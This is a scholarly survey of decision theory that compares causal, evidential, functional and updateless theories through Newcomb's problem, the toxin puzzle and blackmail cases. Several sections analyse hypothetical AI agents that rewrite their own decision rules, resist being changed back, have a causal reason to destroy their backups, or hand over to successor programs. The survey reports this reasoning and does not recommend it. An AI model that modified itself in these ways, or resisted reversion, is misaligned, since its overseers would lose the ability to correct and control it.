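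He does accept a weaker principle. If *no* decision rule could avoid the disaster without binding, it would be unfair to blame a particular rule for failing to. But he can construct rules that avoid it. His *cohesive decision theory* tells an agent to do whatever it would have wanted to bind itself to. It ranks complete strategies, each of which specifies an act for every decision problem the agent might face, by

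$$CoEU(S) = \sum_i ic(w_i : S)\; iu(w_i)$$

where the *w*'s are ways the world might be, *iu* is the agent's initial utility function, and *ic*(*w* : *S*) is the initial probability of *w* on the supposition that the agent follows *S*. Eve's strategy of taking every piece scores −9, so she won't follow it. Unlike Gauthier's and McClennen's proposals, this rule doesn't require her to have made a plan beforehand or to have any special willpower.

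Meacham reports that people often object to his rule by saying an agent should do what looks reasonable given its *current* beliefs. He replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" means whatever standard decision theory recommends. Which beliefs should count as initial is also unclear. Using the first ones the agent happened to have seems arbitrary, so he prefers the ones it ought to have had with no evidence. That is a lot to ask of a real agent, and settling on a plan from an early state of knowledge has other drawbacks.

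### How an agent chooses a policy

In both updateless choice and the authors' preferred version of FDT, the agent selects a *policy*, which specifies an act for each thing the agent might observe. The procedure has five steps.

1. List the available policies.
2. For each policy, work out what would happen if the agent followed it, including how anyone who predicts the agent would respond.
3. Weight the results by the probabilities the agent had before it observed anything.
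4. Select the policy with the highest expected utility.
5. Check what has actually happened and do what the policy specifies for that case.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, puts a million dollars in box B only if she predicts that the agent will take only box B when it sees that both boxes are full. The agent may find box B full or empty, and in either case it can take one box or both, so it has four possible policies.

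| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take only B | Take only B | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only B | $10,010 |

The best policy is to take only B if it is full and to take both boxes if it is empty. An agent that follows this policy and sees the million in B gives up $1,000 it could have taken. It knows what is in the boxes and responds to what it sees, since it takes both when B is empty, but it doesn't repeat step 3 with the new information. If it did, it would take both boxes even when B is full, and a predictor who foresaw this would almost always have left B empty.

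MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, reduce the differences between the theories to the quantity that each one maximises:

$$\text{CDT: } \; \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid do(D = d),\; Obs = o\,]$$
$$\text{EDT: } \; \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid D = d,\; Obs = o\,]$$
$$\text{FDT: } \; \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid do(\tilde D = \tilde d)\,]$$

Here *U* is utility, *D* is the act, *D* with a tilde is the rule that produces the act, *Obs* is what the agent has observed, and *do* marks an outside intervention. A CDT agent sets its act and takes its observations as given. An FDT agent instead sets its decision rule and leaves the observations out of the formula, so the prediction can still vary with the rule.

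FDT also differs from CDT in its notion of causation. This makes no difference with the transparent boxes. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a version of CDT that chose policies without updating would also take one box there. But it does matter when an agent plays against a copy of itself. Suppose two machines in separate rooms run identical programs, and each must cooperate or defect. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Changing one machine's rule has no physical effect on the other, so even an updateless CDT agent defects. An FDT agent treats both machines as running one computation, so it considers only the cases where they act alike, and it cooperates.

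Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two programs to calculators on opposite sides of the world, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but they show the same answer because they compute the same function. However, an FDT agent has to consider what would follow if its own decision function gave a different output. If the function is fixed, this is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 weren't 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory general method for this. A closely related problem is how to find out which things depend on which computations, which they call perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

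A causal theorist can avoid this difficulty by adopting policy selection. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends a policy-based causal theory that gives weight to predictors and simulations of the agent. An agent that follows this theory sometimes disregards its own observations, which Barnett concedes is counterintuitive. He thinks this becomes a virtue when the agent has to give a reliable assurance, as the hitchhiker does.

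### Making oneself act irrationally

The opposing view is that an agent can have excellent reasons to make itself do something irrational. In a well-known example that Parfit took from Schelling, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly but wildly irrational, and he begs the robber to go ahead, so the threats are useless. Taking the drug was rational, even though what he does under its influence is irrational. Like the general's burnt bridge, the drug works only because the opponent can see its effect.

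A two-boxer can likewise say that leaving the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem is an irrational act that one had good reason to bring about. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal decision theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept the consequence that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time.

Kavka's toxin puzzle tests whether an agent can do without the drug. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you *intend* to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether you have that intention. The money will be in your account before the afternoon, and you can keep it even if you don't drink the toxin.

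You would happily accept a day of illness for $1 million, so you would drink the toxin if drinking it earned the money. But you know that you will have no reason to drink it once the money has arrived, and if you are planning to change your mind, you don't now intend to drink it. The contract also forbids you to arrange a penalty for failing to drink, hire a hypnotist to implant the intention, or make yourself forget the relevant facts, which in effect bans both outside devices and self-modification.

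Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly under our control. He regards them as dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting. You have a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it. You can't form an intention just because having it would be profitable, just as you can't believe something because someone offers to pay you to believe it.

Someone who favours resolute choice can reply that you do have a reason to drink, because drinking is part of a plan that makes you a millionaire. Kavka allows that a promise to oneself could help people who take pride in never releasing themselves from one, but he stipulates that you are not such a person. So the puzzle shows that an agent that looks only at the future consequences of each act can't become resolute merely by wanting to, but not that being resolute is irrational. A designer could build a program that always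 carries out its plans, and that program would easily earn the million.

### A causal argument for taking one box

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, tries to remove the conflict without giving up causal decision theory. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but came to think it was somewhat self-pitying to complain that the predictor rewards irrationality.

His solution is to treat the decision as an event separate from the act. In the toxin puzzle, drinking at noon can't affect what the scanner read at midnight. But a decision made before midnight causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, so every cause still comes before its effects. An agent that compares the effects of its possible decisions will therefore decide to drink, because the reward is worth far more than a few hours of illness.

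Spohn illustrates the point with two stories about smoking. In one, a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, so someone with the desire may as well smoke. In the other, the desire itself causes cancer, whether or not the person smokes. A rational person in the second story would avoid having the desire, and so wouldn't smoke. He thinks the toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem are like the second story, because the agent's own decision produces the reading or the prediction.

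The argument is more convincing for the toxin puzzle than for Newcomb's problem, because the billionaire asks for an early decision, whereas people usually hear about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them. Spohn answers that a rational person was committed to taking one box all along and discovers this on reflection, much as you have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without having considered it. He admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account.

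Spohn's account of the toxin puzzle also relies on a strong notion of deciding. On his view, a person who has really decided refuses to reconsider, and won't even think about doing so. If the agent did reconsider at noon, looking only at what drinking would then cause, it would not drink the toxin. Spohn has shown that a causal theorist can have a reason to *become* decided. But the refusal to reconsider binds the agent as willpower or a self-edit would, so a CDT agent that lacks it still needs some way to bind itself.

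### Whether a theory can recommend its own replacement

Many people think CDT's lack of reflective stability is enough to show that something is wrong with the theory. The philosopher Brian Skyrms raised the general issue in 1982, noting that choosing a decision rule for a series of problems is itself a decision problem, so one can apply a rule to the question of whether to adopt it. Meacham makes this precise by calling a rule *self-recommending*, given certain beliefs and values, if the strategies its followers would carry out are among those the rule itself ranks highest.

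A sensible rule can fail this test for harmless reasons. Suppose you know that a coin landed heads, but you will have forgotten by the time you can bet on it. By any decent rule, you should now want to be someone who always bets on heads, because that strategy doesn't depend on your memory. A rule can also fail if you expect your values to change, or if you doubt that you will follow it. An alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar would do best to go and not drink, but should stay at home if he knows he would drink there.

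Meacham sets these cases aside by considering only agents that update their beliefs properly, keep the same values and expect to follow their rule. Both standard theories still fail to recommend themselves, EDT when the boxes are transparent and CDT in Eve's case. He takes this as some reason to look for another rule. If the Binding Principle were true, both failures would be excusable, because an agent that could bind itself would do well in either case. This is partly why it matters whether he is right to reject the principle.

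CDT does better on a similar-sounding test. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposes that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting their own decisions. The version he relies on says that merely expecting to learn something shouldn't let you predict that you will value your options differently. In his small-scale Newcomb's problem, the prizes are $1 and $10 and the predictor is right 90% of the time. Before looking, an EDT agent values taking only the opaque box at $9 and taking both at $2. But it knows that once it has seen what is inside, it will value taking both at $1 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever it sees. A CDT agent passes the test because it values taking both at $1 more before and after looking.

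The two tests give different results because they address different questions. Arntzenius asks whether new information will predictably change how the agent ranks its acts. The self-recommendation test is about how the agent would want itself to act if it could decide in advance, when its choice could still influence the predictor.

Arntzenius supports his test by imagining a friend who shares your beliefs and values but has more information. If the friend can't tell you what they know but can advise you what to do, you should surely follow the advice, and your better-informed future self is like such a friend. In Newcomb's problem, a friend who had looked inside the boxes would tell you to take both. This is a strong argument for two-boxing, but an updateless agent can reply that the predictor also predicts whether you will follow the friend's advice, and people who follow it usually find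 the opaque box empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on self-endorsement. They would reserve the word "rational" for decision procedures that our best theory of choice endorses. They count it in CDT's favour that its flaws can be shown by its own standard, but they don't think a theory is a strong candidate for the correct one if following it means abandoning it as soon as possible.

The usual reply is that which disposition is best to have and which act is best to perform are separate questions. A theory of rational action is meant to answer the second, and someone can consistently hold that the best act for an agent is a bad one for it to be disposed to perform. Also, no decision rule could recommend itself in every possible world, as the threat about alphabetical order illustrates. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Newcomb's problem is different because the predictor responds only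 to what she expects an agent to do, not to how it decides. The difference is real and makes CDT's failure harder to excuse, but it doesn't refute someone who thinks that rationality concerns only what an act can still change.

Comparing how much money the agents make hasn't settled the matter either. Arntzenius devised a case in which EDT agents predictably end up poorer than CDT agents. The Yankees play the Red Sox ten times, with a 90% chance of winning each game, and a bettor backs one team each time. A correct bet on the Yankees pays $1 and a wrong one loses $2, while a correct bet on the Red Sox pays $2 and a wrong one loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the bettor will win it. A CDT agent ignores the announcement, backs the Yankees every time and expects to finish $7 ahead. An EDT agent reasons that, whether the predictor announces a win or a loss,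 it will do $1 better by backing the Red Sox. It therefore backs them every time and expects to lose $7 overall.

Meacham notes that an EDT agent able to bind itself before the announcement would back the Yankees. *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain'cha rich?’* (2012) objects that the Yankees example is subtly incoherent, and *Richness and rationality* (2018) argues that comparing the agents' winnings doesn't resolve the debate about CDT.

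The dispute has little practical effect for an agent that can easily bind itself before the prediction is made, since a CDT agent and an FDT agent would both end up taking one box. They choose differently when it is too late to bind. In Meacham's example, the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born. No binding act can influence her, so a CDT agent takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000, while an FDT agent takes one and usually gets the million. A program would be in this position if someone had studied its code and filled the boxes before switching it on.

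## What the agent would replace itself with

An agent that can still bind itself has to decide what to become. It makes this choice as it makes any other, by comparing the successors it could install and picking the one it expects to do best. What counts as best depends on its standards at the time. If it chooses at time *t*, it picks

$$\sigma^* = \arg\max_{\sigma}\; V_t(\text{install } \sigma)$$

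where σ ranges over the possible successors and *V*<sub>*t*</sub> is the value the agent gives at *t* to installing each one. *V*<sub>*t*</sub> combines the agent's goals at *t*, including any weights for delay, with its way of working out what would follow from the installation. A CDT agent counts the effects of installing a successor. An EDT agent considers what it would expect if it learned that it had installed one.

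The agent's later standards don't appear in the formula, so it prefers a successor that won't adopt new standards tomorrow and act on them against *V*<sub>*t*</sub>. The best successor therefore keeps serving *V*<sub>*t*</sub> indefinitely. It can still learn, and it acts on what it learns when doing so is better by *V*<sub>*t*</sub>, but it always judges its options from the standpoint of time *t*. It has no reason to change its standards again, because the change would be an improvement only by some standard other than *V*<sub>*t*</sub>.

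### Freezing a discount function

The quasi-hyperbolic agent in this example again has β = 0.5, but its daily discount factor is δ = 0.9. On day 0 it gives weight 1 to rewards that day, 0.45 to rewards on day 1, 0.405 to rewards on day 2, and so on. If it doesn't modify itself, then on day 10 it will give weight 1 to rewards that day, 0.45 to rewards on day 11, and so on. If it rewrites itself on day 0, its successor will always give each date's rewards the weight they had on day 0.

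| Agent on day 10 | Value of 10 units on day 10 | Value of 15 units on day 11 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 10 | 6.75 | Takes the 10 |
| Successor installed on day 0 | 1.74 | 2.35 | Waits for the 15 |

The successor's numbers are small because both dates were far away on day 0, but only the ratio between the numbers affects the choice. From day 1 onwards, each day's weight is 0.9 times the previous day's, which is ordinary exponential discounting. The penalty β lowers all later days equally relative to day 0, so it has no effect once day 0 is over. From then on, the successor behaves just like an agent that never had a bias towards the present.

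On day 0, the successor is as impatient as its parent. Offered 10 units today or 15 tomorrow, it takes the 10, because its parent wanted the 10. The parent designs it to be patient only from day 1 onward.

If an identical agent waits until day 3 to rewrite itself, its successor favours day 3 instead. Offered 10 units on day 3 or 15 on day 4, this successor takes the 10, while the one created on day 0 waits. After that the two always agree. The disagreement lasts longer under hyperbolic discounting, where a reward *D* days away gets weight 1/(1 + *D*). On day 100, a successor created on day 0 values a reward tomorrow at 99% of the same reward today, while one created on day 100 values it at 50%. The gap narrows as both age but never closes.

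### The twin Prisoner's Dilemma

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) work out what a CDT agent would replace itself with, in response to the suggestion that programmers can leave decision theory for the AI to fix. They accept that CDT's faults wouldn't matter if CDT agents turned themselves into something satisfactory, but argue that this doesn't happen.

Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and its exact copy, like the game between two identical programs described earlier. The agent's payoffs are as follows.

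| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

As before, a CDT agent defects, because if the copy cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1. The copy defects too, and each gets 1.

Now suppose the agent can change its own program at two points.

1. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself.
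2. Someone copies it.
3. Each copy has a chance to rewrite itself.
4. The two copies play the game.

At time 1, the agent can see that the copying will reproduce whatever program it is running at time 2. If it turns itself into a cooperator, it causes both players to cooperate and gets 2. If it does nothing, both will defect and it gets 1. So a CDT agent accepts the change.

Suppose the agent missed that chance. At time 3 the other copy already exists, and changing its own program won't alter the other's. It calculates that becoming a cooperator would lower its payoff by exactly 1, whatever the value of *p*, so it refuses. The other copy reasons identically and refuses too, so both end up with 1. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this calculation ignores the logical fact that if one copy changed itself, so would the other.

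The agent has the same preferences at both times but calculates consequences from a different point. Soares and Fallenstein use *optimization target* to mean an agent's preferences combined with its method of working out what would happen if it acted differently. A CDT agent's optimization target drifts over time because the agent keeps recalculating from the present. At time 1 the agent foresees this drift and wants to stop it.

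A successor installed at time 1 also resists being changed back. At time 3 it still calculates from the standpoint of time 1, when a single choice determined what both copies would do, so it expects that if it defected, the other copy would too. The change can be worthwhile even if the copying is imperfect. If the other player matches the agent's move 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, the expected payoff is 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting.

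Soares and Fallenstein conclude from this that, in general, a CDT agent at time *t* rewrites itself so that from then on it always does what would have been best according to a causal calculation made at *t*. Its successor does well in Newcomblike problems that begin after *t* but badly in those that began before.

### Son-of-CDT

This successor is Son-of-CDT, the hybrid that Yudkowsky described. According to the entry *Son of CDT* in the online encyclopedia Arbital, Son-of-CDT's choice in Newcomb's problem depends on whether the predictor examined Son-of-CDT itself or only the agent that built it.

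Suppose a CDT agent rewrites itself at 7 a.m. and faces the two boxes at noon. If the predictor scans its program at 8 a.m., the rewrite affects what she finds, so the successor takes only box B, which is nearly always full. If she scanned it at 6 a.m., she could foresee both the rewrite and the final choice, but nothing done at 7 a.m. could affect her scan. The successor therefore takes both boxes, as she expected, and usually gets $1,000.

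As Arbital defines it, Son-of-CDT acts as if it controls anything that is both logically correlated with its choice and causally downstream of its own creation. An FDT agent drops the second condition. An unmodified CDT agent counts only the effects of its present act, so Son-of-CDT falls between them. Any further agents that Son-of-CDT builds keep the same cut-off. A descendant built a year later will still check whether the predictor's knowledge of it traces back to something that happened after 7 a.m. on the day of the original rewrite.

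### Blackmail before and after the rewrite

Soares and Fallenstein use two blackmail cases to argue that the cut-off is harmful even if the agent expects most of its problems to lie in the future.

In *counterfactual blackmail*, an AI agent has grown rich on the stock market. An honest researcher, who can perfectly predict any agent from its source code, obtains the agent's code. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and it will never activate if the agent pays the researcher $100 million in that time. The researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay.

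Once the virus is out, a CDT agent compares losing $100 million with losing $150 million, and pays. The researcher released the virus because they foresaw this. An agent certain to refuse would never have received the demand. Before the researcher obtains the code, a CDT agent can see all this and will bind itself to refuse. If it is sure that the blackmail would otherwise happen, it would pay up to $100 million to bind itself.

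*Retro blackmail* differs only in that the researcher has stolen a copy of the agent's *original* source code, and the agent can modify itself after the theft but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows the agent will have this chance and takes it into account. If the original program would patch itself to refuse, the researcher could deduce this from the stolen code and would leave the agent alone.

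A CDT agent turns the patch down because it reasons that the patch never helps and sometimes costs $50 million. It assumes it can't influence the researcher's simulation of its original program, and considers two cases. If the simulated agent takes the patch, the researcher won't release the virus, and it makes no difference whether the real agent is patched. If the simulated agent declines, the researcher will release the virus, and a patched agent will refuse to pay and lose $150 million instead of $100 million.

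This is why the agent might even pay to avoid the patch. If it thinks the simulated agent will decline the patch with probability *q*, it expects being patched to cost *q* × $50 million. At *q* = 0.5, it would pay up to $25 million to stay unpatched. Soares and Fallenstein note that *q* could consistently be 1, depending on how one draws the causal graph, and that the agent would then pay $49 million. It would then pay the blackmailer too, losing $149 million in total, whereas an agent that accepted the patch would have lost nothing.

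The agent would decline the patch even if the offer came before the researcher stole the code, because the patch cannot change the original program. If a backup survives, someone can find it years later and use it to put the agent in a problem that began before any rewrite. So in the example with the boxes, the agent responds the same way to a predictor who first looks at it at 11 a.m., but studies only a backup from 6 a.m., as to one who scanned it at 6. A CDT agent has a causal reason to destroy its backups, since that would prevent the theft, but its programmers may still remember how they designed it.

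Choosing policies without updating doesn't solve the problem either. An updateless version of CDT refuses to pay in counterfactual blackmail, but Soares and Fallenstein show that it pays in retro blackmail because it still treats the simulation as independent of itself. An agent that treats itself and the simulation as one computation refuses in both cases and doesn't need the patch.

These cases don't require a perfect predictor. The researcher gains $100 million if the agent pays and loses $150 million if it refuses, so a researcher indifferent to risk would release the virus whenever the chance of payment was above 60%. A cautious one would want better odds. The more demanding assumption is that someone can study an early program and forecast what a much more capable successor will do. If nobody can, the cut-off does the agent little harm. People also disagree about whether rivals could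 exploit the cut-off in ordinary bargaining, such as deciding how to split a sum of money.

### When others reward particular rules

People often summarise Son-of-CDT as a hybrid that follows FDT for predictions made after the rewrite and CDT for predictions made before it. One online critic of this summary imagined a CDT agent that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and can keep control, hand over to this hybrid, or hand over to a full FDT agent. The critic expected it to choose the full FDT agent, which would also do well on the earlier predictions and so end up with more paperclips.

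But the CDT agent counts only the paperclips that its choice would *cause*. By that measure, a successor that takes one box in response to a prediction made before the rewrite gives up $1,000. The critic later conceded that the example assumed a handover would make the predictor look again. If she does, her new prediction comes after the rewrite, and the hybrid takes one box too.

A stronger objection is that the best successor depends on what other people reward. Suppose a trading partner will inspect the successor's code and deal only with agents that would take one box even when the prediction is old. If the business is worth $5,000 and a CDT agent expects to face one old prediction with $1,000 at stake, the agent will install a successor that takes one box. The usual summary gets this case wrong, but Soares and Fallenstein's rule gets it right because the partner inspects the code after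 the rewrite, so a causal calculation made at *t* includes the $5,000.

Their rule still describes only what the successor does, but some rewards and penalties depend on how an agent thinks, as in the earlier threat about alphabetical order. So in principle Son-of-CDT could be almost anything.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) excludes such cases by assuming that decision problems are *fair*, meaning that an agent's success depends on what it does and not on the details of how it thinks. Punishing agents for walking east would be fair, since they could walk somewhere else, but punishing them for being written in C++ instead of Python would not. Any proof that an agent would keep its own rule seems to need some assumption of this kind.

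In fair problems, the rule Soares and Fallenstein derived determines how a CDT agent's successor behaves, though many different programs could behave that way. When others reward particular ways of thinking, only the general formula applies, and using it requires knowing who is giving the rewards and for what.

Son-of-CDT also inherits a difficulty from CDT. To calculate the effects of its act, a CDT agent needs a causal model that treats the act as a single event, but a real act arises from many transistors. Soares and Fallenstein add that the line between agent and environment blurs when an agent spreads itself over several machines. Such an agent might also rewrite itself a few lines at a time, which would leave no obvious equivalent of 7 a.m.

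### What an EDT agent would build

An EDT agent also has reasons to replace itself. In *evidential blackmail*, another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, the agent believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million if it received a certain message. The researcher sends the message if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent wouldn't. The message explains all of this and asks for the money.

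An EDT agent that receives the message pays, because it can infer from paying that there is no scandal and it will lose $100 million, and from refusing that there is one and it will lose $150 million. But paying doesn't prevent scandals. An agent disposed to pay gets the message 99.6% of the time and expects to lose $100.2 million overall, while one disposed to refuse expects to lose only $0.6 million. An EDT agent can make this comparison before any message arrives, so it would then pay up to $99.6 million to bind itself to refuse.

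An EDT agent's successor would differ from Son-of-CDT because, in choosing it, the agent considers everything its choice is evidence about, not only what the rewrite would cause. At time 3 in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an EDT agent regards its own choice as evidence about the copy's, so it cooperates without any rewrite. For the same reason, it would accept the patch in retro blackmail, provided it hasn't already learned what the simulated agent does.

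Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that this leads to a different kind of fixed viewpoint. Imagine two similar EDT agents, A and B, in distant places, each about to build a successor. If A builds a successor that helps B, this is evidence that B is building one that helps A, so A builds one that helps B. Later, A's successor learns of another agent, C, whose decisions resemble the successor's but never resembled A's. A fresh EDT agent in the successor's place would help C, because doing so would be evidence that C would help it. But A's choice of successor gave A no evidence about what C would do, so A had no reason to build a successor that would help C.

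On Finnveden's account, the successor tries to benefit the agents its parent was correlated with when the parent modified itself, but doesn't cooperate in the same way in response to new correlations. It also looks for evidence about who those agents were and adjusts whom it helps accordingly.

An updateless agent already does whatever it would have committed itself to, so we might expect it to have no reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues prove a result of this kind for UDT 1.1, a version of the updateless decision theory (UDT) that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT 1.1 agent selects a complete policy at once. For every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same outward behaviour without it. In fair problems the two are equally good, so a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

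Demski and colleagues find the proof unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything in advance, leaving the agent no later decisions to trust. Real agents have to do new thinking as new situations arise. UDT 1.0, Dai's original version, chooses its response to each observation separately, but can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and is told that it is now choosing for the second time. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. A UDT 1.0 agent that expects its other choice to be red presses red, and would do better to rewrite itself as UDT 1.1.

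The comments on *In defense of open minded UDT* contain a more basic challenge, based on Finnveden's argument. A human's decision about whether to program an AI to take some action probably resembles the decisions of other humans and other evolved species, but when the AI decides whether to take that action a thousand years later, on a planet-sized computer, its decision probably resembles those of other superintelligences. If so, even an updateless evidential agent would not want its later self to act on its new correlations with other superintelligences.

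Demski replied that results like his always need assumptions, and that one could rule out this case by assuming that a decision to program an act has the same correlations as the later decision to perform it. His critic agreed that this assumption would probably be enough but doubted that it holds in practice. The example of the superintelligence makes it hard to believe that the assumption holds in general.

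### Goals, rules and identity

A replacement usually keeps the agent's goals. Soares and Fallenstein's CDT agent has the same preferences throughout, and it accepts a successor because it expects the successor to satisfy them better, much as formal work on whether agents preserve their utility functions would suggest.

The exceptions are *indexical* goals, which refer to "me", "here" or "now". The discounting agent always cares most about the current day, but its successor always cares most about day 0, so on day 10 the successor does not want what the unmodified agent would have wanted.

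A comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* generalises the point to any agent that expects its later self to act against its current preferences, but doesn't want to fix a detailed policy because the later self will be able to think better. The comment recommends that such an agent make itself updateless and remove its indexical values. For example, an agent might want money "for me" and be about to split into two copies. If it cares equally about what happens to both, it has a reason to change this goal before the split, because otherwise each copy will want to take the other's money.

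Part of the CDT agent's decision rule survives the rewrite at 7 a.m. The new version no longer calculates from the present moment, and it takes one box when the prediction is made after the rewrite. But every later version keeps the original's 7 a.m. judgement about what it could affect, and none will see a reason to remove it. Even a far more intelligent descendant that understands retro blackmail perfectly will pay.

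It is harder to say whether the successor is the same agent. Perrier (2026) argues in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that one can speak of modifying a system only if something stays unmodified. For ordinary software, version histories and deployment records establish that today's program is a later version of yesterday's. If a system could rewrite the tests for recognising it as the same system, its identity would depend on what an observer chose to hold fixed. Perrier supports this with an abstract algebraic model that does not closely resemble any actual program. Son-of-CDT is also a milder case, because it holds *V*<sub>*t*</sub> fixed through every later change.

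The argument for replacement doesn't depend on whether the successor is the same agent. Demski and colleagues treat an agent at a single moment as the basic unit, and say that one such agent *trusts* another if it wouldn't want to modify the other, given the chance. The two may be stages of one machine, or a programmer and a program. Similarly, a blackmailer who has the original code needs to know only what the machine that now controls the money will do. Identity does matter to an agent that values its own survival. Before it rewrites itself, it has to decide whether the successor would count as itself, and if it decides not, it may turn down a change that other CDT agents would accept.

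## Whether the starting decision rule still matters

A CDT agent's descendants keep its original judgement about what it could affect, but this may make them do only slightly worse in practice. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, has argued that designers should build a CDT agent and let it choose its own successor. In a 2018 exchange with Yudkowsky, he put the odds of a good outcome for humanity above 99% if a superintelligent CDT agent had the right goals. He wanted researchers to work less on decision theory and more on problems such as how to give an AI goals that refer to the outside world.

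### The case for starting with CDT

Cohen considers programmers writing code that takes in observations and outputs actions. If the code can affect the world *only* through the actions it outputs, the best program for a given goal always takes the action with the best effects, which makes it a CDT agent. This condition fails whenever someone reads, predicts or copies the code, as Parfit's driver does when she predicts whether the hitchhiker will pay. The best program then depends on who is doing this and what they reward.

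Cohen thinks a CDT agent can work this out for itself. If another program would do more for its goal, it can shut itself down and start that program, on the same computer or somewhere else. He defines Son-of-CDT as whichever program would do best, so he doubts that any new decision theory could beat it. The argument needs four premises:

- The programmers can give the agent the goal they want it to have.
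- The right way to judge a program is by what running it would cause.
- The agent can apply this standard as well as the programmers can, and can install the program it picks.
- The agent does nothing disastrous before it hands over.

Cohen accepts that the original agent would do badly in some problems before it rewrote itself. For example, it would defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. This hardly matters if it rewrites itself within seconds, but it could matter a great deal if it negotiates with another AI first. Cohen also considers it a weakness of FDT that nobody has fully defined an FDT agent, so programmers can't simply decide to build one.

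### The ultimatum game

Yudkowsky's reply uses the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of $10 and both get nothing if the responder refuses. Suppose the proposer is a CDT agent and the responder is an FDT agent (Yudkowsky speaks of LDT, the wider family). The responder predictably refuses any offer below $9.99. The CDT agent treats this as fixed, so it offers $9.99 and keeps a cent.

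Yudkowsky argues that the CDT agent won't solve this problem by building a stubborn successor that never offers more than $5. It predicts that the responder will hold out against whatever it builds, so it expects a stubborn successor to get nothing and a compliant one to get a cent, and it builds the compliant one. The responder makes the demand because it has already simulated this reasoning. As in retro blackmail, the CDT agent assumes that it can't influence a simulation of itself. An FDT agent in its place would refuse, because it would see that the responder gains from the demand only if the agent gives in.

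The responder can get $9.99 only if the CDT agent is very sure that the responder won't back down. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability *r* that the responder will accept $5 when faced with a stubborn successor. The agent then expects a stubborn successor to earn 5*r* dollars, which is more than the cent left by a $9.99 demand if *r* is above 0.2%. If the responder demanded $8 instead, leaving $2, the agent would prefer a stubborn successor only if *r* were above 40%. So a moderate demand is more likely to succeed against an agent that is unsure how firm the responder is.

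Cohen asked whether a CDT agent with no rivals could avoid all this by replacing itself before any such responder existed. Yudkowsky said no, because a later responder could still work out what the original program would do. The programmers can affect what that responder finds because they choose the original program, which already exists by the time the agent can act. So if they expect a responder to study it one day, they would have a reason not to start with CDT, even if they care only about causal effects.

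Yudkowsky thought a first advanced AI might safely use CDT to carry out one limited task, if it considered only things nearby in space, time and probability, wasn't superintelligent in every domain, and couldn't freely modify itself. Under this plan, the designers would have to prevent the replacement that Cohen relies on. Yudkowsky also wanted them to understand the more advanced theory before deciding to do without it. He compared them to a programmer who chooses a simple sorting method because it is easier to debug. He would trust that programmer more if they also understood the complicated method.

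### Whether the successor can escape

Cohen's main answer is that nobody can say which agents count as a CDT agent's offspring. A CDT agent can create other agents in countless ways and anywhere in the world, so the responder needs a rule for which ones to treat harshly. Cohen tries several rules and finds that each covers far too many agents.

| Whom the responder treats harshly | Who else this includes |
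|---|---|
| Any agent created after a CDT agent existed | Everyone from now on, because some humans already follow CDT |
| Any such agent whose goals resemble the CDT agent's | Every future AI with human-like goals |
| Any agent that a CDT agent made on purpose, and whatever that agent makes on purpose | Any AI whose developers follow CDT, once did, or had parents who did |

Under any of these rules, the responder would probably treat an FDT agent built by today's researchers just as badly, so they would gain nothing by building one. If the responder does treat some kind of agent fairly, a CDT agent with the same goal will find out which kind and build one.

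Cohen's objection is a good answer to a responder that judges the proposer by its ancestry alone. It is less effective against one that has read the original program and calculated that it would build a compliant successor. This responder needs to know only that the proposer came from that program. It couldn't make the same prediction about an AI from the fact that a programmer's grandmother believed in CDT, since nobody can run the grandmother's source code. So the objection succeeds only if nobody can study the original program closely enough to predict what it would build.

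Cohen also argues that the responder's policy makes the problem unfair by the standard used to defend FDT, which sets unfair problems aside. A responder that takes $5 from one proposer and refuses it from another is reacting to who built them rather than what they do. Defenders of CDT can ignore this responder if defenders of FDT can ignore people who hate FDT agents. But that wouldn't help a CDT agent that met such a responder, and Cohen doubts the value of research that ignores unfair problems.

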